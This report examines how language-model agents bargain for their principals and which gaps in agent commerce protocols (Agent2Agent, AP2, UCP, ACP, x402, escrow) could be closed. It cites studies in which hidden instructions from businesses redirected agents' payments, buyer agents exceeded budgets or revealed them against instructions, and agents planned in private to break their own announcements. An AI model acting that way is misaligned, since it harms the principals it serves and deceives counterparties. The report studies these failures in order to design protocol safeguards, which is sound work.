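Researchers have let language models bargain in simulated shops, on game boards and, in one case, over the real belongings of 69 people. Some of the resulting failures only move money from one side to the other. If the company's agent pays $180 a room when the hotel would have taken $150, the hotel gains $1,200 at the company's expense. Other failures leave both sides worse off. If the talks collapse and the rooms stay empty, the hotel loses $6,000 in revenue and the company goes without rooms it valued above their price. Most marketplace studies measure bad deals for one side, while the evidence on losses to both sides comes mainly from more abstract games.

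### Simulated markets

In the Microsoft study *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets for restaurants and contractors. Each customer and each business had its own agent. A customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music, and got no value from an order that lacked any of them. The customer's agent had to find the business that offered everything at the lowest price. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

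The customers' agents rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and usually ignored the third. A hotel that replied within a second and asked for $170 a room could therefore beat one that replied a minute later and asked for $150. This hurt customers when the proposals differed in quality, as they often did. When agents could consider 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brought in more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accepted.

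Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. Hidden instructions often redirected all of these three models' payments to the dishonest business.

Nobody appears to have rerun this marketplace with the models of late 2026. Two newer tests suggest that the order of options still affects agents' choices, although neither measures how agents bargain. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires a model to pass a check for order effects before its choices are interpreted. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents strongly favor the options they see first.

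### Haggling over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and real estate. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for each of 50 products. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers set five budgets per product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and capped each negotiation at 30 rounds.

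Some buyers made over-budget purchases, at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Sellers also broke their instructions by selling below cost, at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%.

Buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Some buyers even paid more than the retail price. They had told the seller their budget, although they had been instructed to avoid this, and the seller then asked for that amount.

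Zhu and colleagues also counted deadlocks, in which the agents used all 30 rounds without agreeing or walking away. Most involved weaker buyers with low budgets. A deadlock wastes computing time, but when the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, no price would have suited both sides. Missed deals at budgets above the seller's cost are more serious because some price would have. GPT-4o-mini and o3 closed fewer deals than average as sellers at every budget level, so they probably missed some of these deals. GPT-4o-mini also earned the highest profit rate on the deals it closed, which is the tradeoff Fearon's account predicts.

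These models are now well out of date, and their exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The advantage of having the stronger agent may persist as models change, because it depends on the difference between two models. Against DeepSeek-R1, sellers with weaker models earned 7% to 14% less than sellers who also used DeepSeek-R1, and buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who also used it.

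### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between agents over real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without asking anyone to approve the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

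Anthropic ran the same market three more times without having people exchange anything. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

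The participants did not notice a difference between the deals of Opus agents and those of Haiku agents, which they rated 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

The market worked, but it was an easy test. The participants were volunteers and colleagues who had to meet in person, so they had good reasons to keep their agents' promises. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Anthropic also developed both of the models it compared.

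### Promises that agents break

Several experiments from 2026 measure whether models keep their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the rules of six simple games, a promise that each model had supposedly made, and the other players' promises. Each model then chose its action in private. The researchers told each model to maximise its own payoff and did not penalise broken promises.

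The models broke 56.6% of the promises. A model broke its promise 72.9% of the time when it could gain without hurting the group, but only 38.4% of the time when its gain would hurt the group. Since the researchers had assigned the promises, a model might not have treated them as its own.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that problem by letting the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. Before each announcement, every agent wrote a private plan, so the researchers could compare its plan, announcement and action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

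No model was reliably honest or dishonest. For example, Claude did everything it announced in one game but broke 61.9% of its announcements in another. When agents broke their word most often, their private plans already included over 90% of the breaches.

One of the games shows how broken promises can hurt everyone. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner pays a fifth of the extra cost and gains $6.80. If all five order the expensive dish, each gains $2. The GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish, but they ordered the expensive one almost every time and ended up with $2 each.

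The diners need a conditional commitment, in which each promises to order the cheap dish if all the others do. Making each announcement binding would not be enough. A diner does better with the expensive dish whatever the others order, so an agent that knew its announcement was binding would have a reason to announce that dish. Yolum and Singh's notation can express a conditional commitment, but the checkout protocols have no field for one.

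A count of broken promises can also be misleading. The Llama agents in the same game went against their announcements 98.4% of the time, but they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, so they earned almost the full $3.

Some models broke fewer announcements when the game was repeated. In the diners' game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% in every round. Reputation may therefore be a weaker safeguard between agents than Fearon's account of repeated dealings suggests, at least over ten rounds.

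Shi and colleagues also mixed models from different companies. Some models treated an announcement as a commitment and others treated it as non-binding, which produced earnings gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted until the tenth. A company and a hotel whose agents use different models could similarly disagree about whether a price offered "until 18:00" is binding. A standard field that marks an offer as binding would remove the ambiguity.

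An agent may also fail to keep a promise because it can't. *Empty Commitments* (2026) separates promises that an agent can't carry out from those it breaks for gain. A hotel's agent that promises 40 rooms without access to the reservation system would be making the first kind. Penalties would do little to prevent such promises, but a check before the agent commits, like Talea's reservation of rooms, would catch them.

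### Contracts that software enforces

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares promises with enforced contracts. Two agents cross a small board of coloured squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and apart from two spare chips, one agent has only red chips and the other only blue. On most boards, at least one agent needs the other's help. An agent can promise to supply the chips for some of the other's later steps and then refuse when the time comes.

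Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On average, they failed to keep 32% of their promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The average includes cases where players had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. Software stored the terms in a fixed format and transferred the chips automatically, and a player who could not hand over the chips it owed scored zero. The two players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. This is direct evidence that enforcement can recover value that both sides would otherwise lose. However, most of the models were old, and nearly all played each board only once under each type of contract.

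The format of the contract mattered. The table shows how often both players finished on boards where neither could do so alone.

| Type of agreement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play | 46% |
| Contract in a fixed format, which software enforced | 79% |

Agents with a contract in ordinary language did worse than agents with no contract. Neither kind of contract usually covered all the help the agents needed, but those with a contract in ordinary language made fewer additional deals, often because they thought the contract was enough. Worse contract terms were not the cause. Two agents that settle a hotel booking in free text might similarly stop before they have agreed on terms for withdrawal.

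Enforcement also benefited the two sides unequally. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player did not gain significantly. Similarly, a hotel with the last free rooms in town may have little reason to accept an enforceable contract.

### A loss that nobody causes by mistake

The newest models can also miss a joint gain even when both reason correctly. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on what economists call the hold-up problem. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000 after the $8,000 cost, but makes it worthless to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer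 can offer $1,000, and the seller's best choice is to accept. A seller that expects this will not adapt the product.

The researchers ran 1,440 games under five sets of rules. Hoppe and Schmitz had earlier tested four of these on people:

| Rule after the seller decides whether to adapt | People: pairs in which the seller adapted | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer offers any price | 41.5% | 0% |
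| The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

Under the fifth rule, which only named $15,000 as a common price, no seller adapted the product either. When the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would buy the product anyway, no seller paid to adapt it, even with an option contract.

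At $15,000, the buyer would be worse off with the rule that works, because the buyer gains $7,000 from the adapted product but nearly $10,000 from buying the ordinary one for almost nothing. But at $11,000, both would be better off with the rule, since the seller would earn $3,000 and the buyer $11,000.

The last row of the table is a problem for protocols, because binding the seller to sell at $15,000 was not enough. The rule that worked also stopped the two sides from making any other deal, which would be hard for a checkout protocol to enforce because the buyer could open a new session or use a different protocol. Where an outsider can verify the work, a simpler remedy is to make payment depend on it. For example, if the company wanted the hotel to refit a hall for its event, it could put the money into escrow until an evaluator had confirmed the refit.

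### Threats

Experiments on threats between bargaining agents appear to be much rarer. In Bansal and Zhu's simulated markets, an agent that disliked an offer could refuse it or keep talking, but it could not punish the other side. The closest thing to a threat on Wyse's boards was an ultimatum. When the agents negotiated over points, a player who did not need help and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer gained an average of 7.4 points, out of a possible transfer of 20, because it could manage alone.

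*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) covers threats against an agent that has to approve something. In about three-quarters of refusals, the agent replied that the threat had no bearing on its decision. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests four ways of deflecting a threat toward something the agent's principal does not mind losing. One of its prompts tells the model to give in to highly effective threats and ignore empty ones. Its results therefore show how well a model follows a policy on threats, not how often ordinary shopping agents would make threats or retaliate.

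### Which failures a protocol rule could catch

The table applies four possible protocol rules to the failures.

| Failure | Who loses | Signed limit | Expiry rule | Right of withdrawal | Handoff to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending over budget | The buyer | **Yes**, if software outside the agent enforces it | No | Only if the buyer notices in time | **Yes**, if the manager checks the total |
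| Accepting the first offer | The buyer, if a better offer was coming | No, the price is within the limit | **Yes**, if no one may accept before a set time and the agent then compares offers | Only if a better offer arrives in time | Only if the manager sees the other offers |
| Yielding to manipulation | The buyer | Caps the loss | No | Only if the buyer finds out in time | Perhaps, but the manager may believe the same claims |
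| Breaking an agreement | The other side, and sometimes both | No | No | No, unless leaving carries a penalty | No, the breach comes after approval |
| Threatening | The target, and both if the sender carries out the threat | Caps what the target can pay | No | Perhaps, if the target can safely undo the deal later | Perhaps, if the manager sees the threat |

Overspending is the easiest failure to prevent. Zhu's buyer agents received their budget only as a prompt instruction, so nothing stopped a model that exceeded it. A wallet that checked a signed limit, as in AP2, would have refused any payment over the budget, but it would still have allowed the purchases above the retail price, because those were within the budget.

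FIPA's version of the Contract Net prevents the buyer's agent from choosing before the deadline for proposals. If the company's agent had to wait until 15:30, a hotel would gain nothing by answering first. An expiry time on each offer would help less because it wouldn't require the agent to wait, and the agents in Microsoft's market did not wait even though they were free to.

Project Deal gives a reason to doubt that handing deals to people for approval would catch many bad prices. Participants who could not tell afterwards that they had a weaker agent would probably have approved its deals beforehand. But approval could catch other kinds of mistakes. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and he would surely have stopped the purchase if the agent had asked him.

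The table does not include the rule that worked against broken agreements in the experiments. Wyse's software transferred the chips itself and took away a player's whole score if the player did not have the chips it owed. Escrow can transfer money in the same way, but it cannot transfer hotel rooms.

A handoff to a person is the most promising of the four rules against threats, because the person could call the hotel, complain to its owner or refuse. But none of these experiments tested whether people who receive a threat through an agent resist it better than the agent would alone.

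## What the protocols share, where they differ and who can change them

Some of the rules that could prevent these failures already exist, but they are scattered across several protocols and many are optional. The table applies the four tests to the main protocols, using ERC-8183 as the example of escrow. "Defined" means that the specification contains a full answer to the test's question. "Partly" means that it contains only a partial answer, or that the answer is in an optional part.

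| Protocol | Binding offer | Revocation | Handoff to a person | Dispute handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | **Absent**: a price is only text or application data | **Partly**: the buyer can ask to cancel, with no rule on refunds or penalties | **Partly**: a task can wait for approval, but the seller cannot check that a person gave it | **Absent**: no way to make a claim |
| AP2 | **Partly**: the seller signs the price but can replace it | **Absent**: an open mandate expires, but its signer has no procedure for recalling it | **Defined**: unclear purchases go back to the buyer while the clock runs | **Partly**: rules for checking evidence, but no judge or remedy |
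| UCP | **Partly**: optional signature, and the price can change before completion | **Partly**: free before the order, and afterwards left to the seller's terms | **Defined**: the seller gives a reason and a link while the clock runs | **Absent**: the label "dispute" starts no procedure |
| ACP | **Partly**: a quote can have an expiry time, but the seller need not honour it | **Partly**: free before completion, with no rule afterwards | **Partly**: statuses for approval, but no rule on whose approval counts | **Absent**: left to card networks and courts |
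| x402 | **Partly**: an optional signed offer is evidence of the price | **Partly**: only an optional scheme provides for refunds | **Absent** | **Partly**: the same scheme allows an outside arbiter |
| Escrow (ERC-8183) | **Partly**: software holds the buyer's money, not the rooms | **Defined**: the buyer can leave until it pays in, and later only the evaluator or the deadline can release it | **Absent**: the evaluator may be a program | **Partly**: the evaluator decides, with no rules of evidence and no appeal |

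Only three of the 24 entries are "defined", and none of the six protocols fully defines a binding offer or dispute handling.

### Safeguards begin at payment

The strongest protections cover the buyer's money. AP2 lets a wallet refuse a payment above a signed limit, ACP caps the payment token, and escrow withholds the $6,000 from the hotel until an evaluator approves. The company can be fairly confident that its agent will not spend more than $7,200, but much less confident that a room offered at $150 will still cost $150 an hour later.

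This follows from the problems the designers set out to solve. AP2's documentation says that payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which leaves it unclear who is accountable when an agent does it instead. UCP's website assures sellers that they will keep control and remain the "merchant of record", the business that is financially liable for the sale. A protocol can establish accountability and keep sellers in control without making them hold a price. UCP's guide to using AP2 overstates the protection when it claims that signed checkouts ensure "the price and terms don't change mid-flow". A signature lets the buyer detect a change, but the hotel can still sign a new checkout at $200.

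It is unclear which protocol should cover the bargaining that comes before payment. AP2's designers expect agents to negotiate prices, but they leave the details of shopping to a commerce protocol. UCP is such a protocol, but its basic checkout has no field for a counter-offer, so agents have to haggle in Agent2Agent messages. The Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that now hosts Agent2Agent, argues that a general protocol cannot define every rule for commerce and that such rules belong in extensions. Each choice makes sense for its own protocol, because a smaller specification is easier to implement, but together they leave agents to write an offer of $145 as ordinary text in a chat.

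Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared 18 agent protocols. Most had increasingly mature rules for delivering messages and describing their format, but did little to help agents clarify a request or check that they understood it the same way. In their example, an agent told to book a flight to Springfield has to find out which Springfield the user means. Agents face the same kind of question when they have to work out whether "until six" is a promise.

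The late start matters most for threats. If the company's agent gives in to a threat in the chat, the checkout begins with the new price already agreed, and every signature and limit may then work as intended even though the threat changed the price.

### A gap analysis of five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro examined a related question, whether agent protocols contain what a group of agents would need to make decisions together. They assessed specifications as of June 2026 on six dimensions of governance:

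- **Membership:** how agents join or leave the group and receive roles.
- **Deliberation:** how they put forward and challenge arguments.
- **Voting:** how the group combines its members' preferences.
- **Dissent preservation:** whether the decision keeps a record of minority views.
- **Human escalation:** when and how a decision passes to a person with authority over it.
- **Audit:** whether a tamper-evident record lets others reconstruct the decision.

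A protocol scored two points for each dimension it fully supported, one for partial support and none if the dimension was absent, for a maximum of 12. Kang and Diponegoro counted only what the specification itself contains, not what developers could build with it.

| Protocol | Purpose | Partial support | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connecting agents to tools and data | Audit | 1 |
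| Agent2Agent | Passing tasks between agents | Membership | 1 |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | Exchanging structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Judging which agents to trust | Membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully supported any dimension, and voting, dissent preservation and human escalation were absent from all five.

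The scores are a limited guide to how well a protocol handles bargaining. Kang and Diponegoro's main example is a company that wants five agents to decide together whether a system design meets its compliance rules. A hotel and its customer don't vote on a price, so a protocol could lack voting and dissent preservation, worth four of the 12 points, and still handle their deal well. A protocol could also score all 12 points without making any offer binding.

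The finding on human escalation seems to conflict with UCP, which was not among the five protocols. Under UCP, a seller that hands a checkout to a person must give a reason and provide a link for the handoff. This rule seems to fit the paper's written definition, which requires conditions and a mechanism for sending decisions to a human authority. But Kang and Diponegoro apply that definition more narrowly, to a group's decisions. In their example, the question goes to a vice-president when the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6, and she decides for all of them. They do not count a feature of the Model Context Protocol for requesting a user's input during a task. In UCP, the company's manager decides only whether her own company will buy. She has no authority over the hotel, so she cannot require it to honour its $150 offer.

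Even so, Kang and Diponegoro's verdict on Agent2Agent looks too strict. An Agent2Agent server can pause a task until a person approves it, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission to go ahead. Kang and Diponegoro do not discuss this feature, which arguably earns one point for partial support under their own scoring rule.

Some of the paper's facts also need correcting:

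- Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, not in 2026.
- Version 1.0.1 of May 2026 did not introduce extensions. AP2 was already using them in its version 0.1.
- IBM's protocol was no longer a separate project by June 2026, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) confirms.
- IBM's protocol earned its point for deliberation through bargaining messages that its published interface does not appear to contain. Without them, its score falls to 1.

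Kang and Diponegoro point out that nobody had proposed a governance extension for Agent2Agent after it had been public for more than six months. It had actually been public for about 14 months, which strengthens their argument. The project's four example extensions, which cover functions such as timestamps and request tracing, do not define offers or disputes.

The paper concludes that governance is a missing layer above current protocols rather than a missing feature within them. But it accepts that developers could, in theory, add all six dimensions to Agent2Agent through extensions, and it estimates that the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months. Two-party bargaining probably needs a smaller addition, since an extension for binding offers requires no new layer, although someone must still write it and others must adopt it.

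### Who decides on changes

Agent2Agent has the most fully documented process for making changes. In August 2026 the protocol moved within the Linux Foundation to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). A technical steering committee decides on changes. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, which predates the move, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each appoint one member. All eight sell software or computing services, and none is a hotel group, a card network or a consumer organisation.

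The committee prefers consensus. If it has to vote at a meeting, at least half the members must be present and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could decide a vote if four attended. Under the rules, the committee is also due to settle its permanent composition about 18 months after the project began, which would be around December 2026, though it may choose another date.

Anyone can publish an extension, but to have the project adopt it, an outsider would follow the steps in A2A Protocol's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*:

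1. Open an issue in the project's public code repository that describes the extension, explains why the core protocol is not enough and sketches a technical approach.
2. Discuss the proposal publicly and persuade one of the project's maintainers to sponsor it. The maintainer then creates an experimental repository.
3. Develop the extension until it has at least one production-quality implementation, full documentation, evidence of adoption or interest, and people committed to maintaining it.
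4. Ask the steering committee to vote on official status.

A researcher with an idea for binding offers could complete the first step in an afternoon, but the third is much harder without a company willing to build and run the software. Even after an extension becomes official, no one has to use it. The project's software kits may leave it out, and those that include it must keep it off until a developer turns it on. Moving an extension into the core protocol requires another proposal and another vote.

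Two working groups at the FIDO Alliance will develop AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. The payments group is also working from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a foundation for the groups to evaluate and develop further, so the eventual standard may differ from AP2 version 0.2. Outsiders can suggest changes in AP2's public repository, but only FIDO members can join the working groups.

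UCP's technical councils, each responsible for a domain, control every feature whose name begins with "dev.ucp". A group of hotels could use its own binding-offer extension without a council's agreement, but would need that agreement to make the extension part of UCP itself. UCP names Amadeus, Booking.com, Expedia, Google, Hilton, Marriott and Trip.com as co-developers of its work on lodging. These companies know how hotel bookings work, but most of them sell rooms or earn money when others do, and a rule that stopped hotels from raising a quoted price would cost some of them revenue. UCP's roadmap lists loyalty benefits, tools for recommending additional products, and expansion to more countries and industries, but not price holds or disputes. The project says its plans may change.

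ACP has no comparable outside body. OpenAI and Stripe maintain the protocol they created, and outsiders can submit proposals through its public repository. x402 also accepts proposals through a public repository, and its maintainers took about two months to merge the scheme for escrow and refunds. Adopting a new escrow rule requires even less permission, because two parties can agree to use a program that contains it, as long as their agents' software supports that program.

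### Work at other standards bodies

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework for card payments by agents and invited public comments until 30 September 2026. The draft concerns authorisations that have to last beyond one payment, such as those for recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", which would let the companies involved in a payment register, look up and manage a consumer's authorisation before, during and after the purchase.

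Such a service could close several of AP2's gaps. If both hotels' payments had to be checked against one shared record, a faulty agent could not spend the company's $7,200 limit twice. If a manager cancelled her authorisation, the change could be recorded where it was available to every wallet and card network, and a bank could retrieve the record in a dispute. But the proposal is still a draft that may lead to specifications, and it covers only card payments. It would improve the record of what the buyer had authorised but would not make the hotel's offer any harder to withdraw.

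The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry standards and open protocols and includes research on agents' security and identity. That research could help a hotel establish which company an agent represents, as any binding deal requires. The initiative's stated priorities do not include rules for offers or threats.

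### Supporters and users

A protocol's rules matter only if agents use the protocol, and most published adoption figures do not measure use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 organisations supporting Agent2Agent in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 supporting AP2. An organisation can support a protocol without sending any messages through it. The Agentic AI Foundation's membership, which reached 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), is even weaker evidence of use, because the foundation hosts several projects and a member may care about only one.

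UCP's website names 50 endorsers, including the hotel groups Accor, Choice Hotels, Hilton, IHG, Marriott and Wyndham, although the protocol's rules for hotel bookings are still a draft. Endorsements also overlap. Stripe helped create ACP and co-develops UCP, so adding up the two protocols' supporters counts it twice and does not show which protocol it will favour.

Named deployments are better evidence. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei uses Agent2Agent to connect the assistant on its phones to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is integrating with such assistants so that users can send messages and make calls through them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run Agent2Agent agents on their cloud services. The foundation also reports production use in finance and supply chains, but gives no figures for tasks or transactions. When a phone assistant uses WeChat to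 place a call, the two cooperate on the user's behalf and have no price to negotiate, so even heavy use of this kind would reveal little about how the protocol performs when principals have opposed interests.

Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. This figure is hard to compare with the 150 supporters because it depends on which firms were sampled and what counts as use.

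Transactions are easiest to measure on blockchains, where payments are public, and most of the x402 payments that researchers have counted there were tiny. The most concrete figure for ACP is the dozen or so Shopify merchants that were selling through AI tools in March 2026. Neither measure covers the whole market, and both may be out of date. But they suggest that agents still rarely bargain with each other over sums like $6,000, so a new rule would disrupt few existing deals, but there would also be few deals to test it on.

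## How a conflict-reduction norm could be written into a protocol

A conflict-reduction norm is a rule of conduct meant to make threats, failed bargains or costly retaliation between agents less likely. Earlier research on agents and the current protocols suggest at least six. A protocol can only enforce a norm if software can tell whether an agent has followed it, and the six differ widely in this respect:

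| Norm | Where the idea comes from | Can software check it? | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers have an expiry time, and their makers keep to it | FIPA's reply deadlines and ACP's quotes | **Yes**, from dated and signed messages | Whether the seller has the goods |
| A party may leave a deal for a set price | Sandholm and Lesser | **Yes**, from the signed terms and the payments | Payments outside the protocol |
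| An agent proves its authority before it commits | AP2 and Eberhardt and Habiba | **Yes**, from signatures and limits | Whether the person understood what they signed |
| The parties name an arbiter in advance | MPAC and x402's escrow scheme | **Partly**: who ruled | Whether the ruling was fair |
| An agent pauses and consults a person before it retaliates | The handoffs in UCP and AP2 | **Partly**: the delay and the person's signature | Whether an act is retaliation |
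| An agent makes no threats | Clifton's concern about credible threats | **No** | Most threats |

A norm can be easier to check if it is worded in terms of actions rather than motives. If a hotel cancels a company's other bookings after an argument, software cannot determine whether the hotel acted out of spite or because a pipe burst. But it can detect that the hotel cancelled confirmed bookings while a dispute was open. A rule could require a day's delay and a manager's signature for every such cancellation, whatever the reason. Software could check that rule, but the rule would also slow down a hotel with a burst pipe.

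### A right of withdrawal as an AP2 constraint

A protocol could include a simple right of withdrawal that lets a buyer cancel an acceptance within 30 minutes, at a cost of at most 10% of the price. For the $6,000 hotel booking, the cost would be at most $600. This rule is an invented example that is not part of any protocol, and its round figures are not recommendations.

AP2 defines two constraints for checkouts, which limit the merchants and the items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds eight for payments, on matters such as the amount, the payee and the date. None of the ten covers withdrawal or refunds. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation does include a return policy, but the policy consists of the words "30-day returns", which a simple numerical check cannot evaluate. The hotel would have to state its terms as numbers in the checkout, and the company would have to state in its open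 checkout mandate what it will accept:

| Field | Who sets it | Value in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | The rule's publisher | "com.example.withdrawal_right" |
| Shortest acceptable window | The company | 1,800 seconds |
| Highest acceptable cost | The company | 1,000 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 10% |
| Window offered | The hotel | 1,800 seconds |
| Refund on withdrawal | The hotel | 540,000 cents |
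| Total and currency | The hotel | 600,000 cents, US dollars |

The hotel states the refund instead of the fee because it could comply with a limit on fees and still keep more money by calling it something else, such as a service charge. The rule also has to specify the unit for amounts, because AP2's examples show the price of the same purchase as 199.0 in the checkout and 19900 in the payment mandate.

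If *P* is the total, *R* the refund and *m* the highest acceptable cost in basis points, the check works as follows:

1. Look for the withdrawal terms in the signed checkout. If they are missing, fail.
2. Confirm that the total and the refund are whole numbers of cents in the same currency. If not, fail.
3. Compare the windows. If the hotel offers less time than the company requires, fail.
4. Pass if 10,000 × (*P* − *R*) ≤ *m* × *P*. Otherwise, fail.

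In the hotel case, both sides of the last comparison equal 600 million, so the checkout just passes. If the refund were one cent lower, the checkout would fail.

The hotel runs this check and has a reason to be lenient, but the company's agent can also run it before accepting. AP2's dispute rules also require anyone who later examines the documents to repeat the merchant's checks.

The hotel can learn from the constraint what the company will accept, just as it could from a limit on the room price. If every buyer used the same figures, the hotel would learn nothing about this buyer from them, which is a reason to publish 30 minutes and 10% as defaults.

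The constraint only ensures that the company has the right to withdraw. To use that right, the company needs a message that AP2 does not yet have. AP2 allows developers to define new types of mandate, so the rule could add a withdrawal mandate, which the company's agent would use to prove that it is authorized to give up the booking and lose $600. AP2 also requires whoever receives a mandate to return a signed receipt, whether they accept or reject it, so a hotel that refused a withdrawal would have to put its refusal in writing.

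### One withdrawal and one refusal

If the company calls off its event, the withdrawal might go like this:

1. At 16:50 the hotel signs a checkout for 40 rooms at $6,000, with the withdrawal terms.
2. At 17:00 the company's agent accepts with a closed mandate. The hotel's code checks the constraint, and it passes.
3. At 17:01 the hotel returns a signed checkout receipt. The window starts at the time on the receipt, so it closes at 17:31.
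4. At 17:30 the company's agent sends the withdrawal mandate to the hotel and a copy to the company's wallet, which signs and dates it.
5. The hotel signs a receipt for the withdrawal, puts the rooms back on sale and refunds $5,400.

The rule has to define when the window starts because a minute can matter. If the half-hour ran from the acceptance at 17:00, the company's message would arrive exactly at the deadline. The hotel writes the time on the receipt and could backdate it to shorten the window, so the company's agent should compare that time with its own clock. The wallet's copy protects the company if the hotel claims the withdrawal arrived late, though the hotel may reasonably object that the company chose the wallet.

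The refund also creates a problem with AP2's budget constraint for repeated purchases, which adds each approved payment to a running total but has no step for subtracting a refund. A company with a budget of $7,200 would have $6,600 left after the withdrawal, but the constraint would let its agent spend only $1,200. If the company had withdrawn to book a cheaper hotel, it would probably need a new mandate first. The withdrawal rule should therefore specify how a refund changes the budget.

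Now suppose the hotel's software does not recognise the constraint. It returns the "unresolved_constraint" error, and the agent can ask the manager to approve the purchase herself. If she does, she accepts 40 rooms for $6,000 on the hotel's ordinary terms, without the right of withdrawal. She may not notice, because she sees the checkout the hotel signed but not the condition it failed to meet. The approval screen should warn her that the hotel did not accept her withdrawal terms.

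A hotel that understands the constraint but dislikes it should return a different error, "invalid_mandate", which AP2 treats as final. The agent would then look for another hotel. But the hotel could pretend not to understand, hoping a busy manager would approve the booking without the right.

A hotel might also agree to the terms and then keep the whole $6,000 when the company withdraws. The company would have the signed terms, the dated receipt and perhaps a signed refusal. It could use them to ask its bank for a chargeback or to sue, but AP2 would not return the money. Escrow could return it if the parties programmed it to pay $600 to the hotel and $5,400 to the company on a valid withdrawal.

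### The same rule in Agent2Agent and UCP

The figures and the comparison would stay the same in the other protocols, but most of what surrounds them would change:

| | AP2 constraint | Agent2Agent extension | UCP capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** | A unique type | A web address | A name tied to a web domain, such as "com.example.shopping.withdrawal" |
| **Where the hotel states its terms** | In the signed checkout | In the metadata of a message or artifact, with a signature only if the extension adds one | In new checkout fields, with a signature if AP2 is active |
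| **How the company withdraws** | With a new type of mandate | With a new operation | With a new operation on the order |
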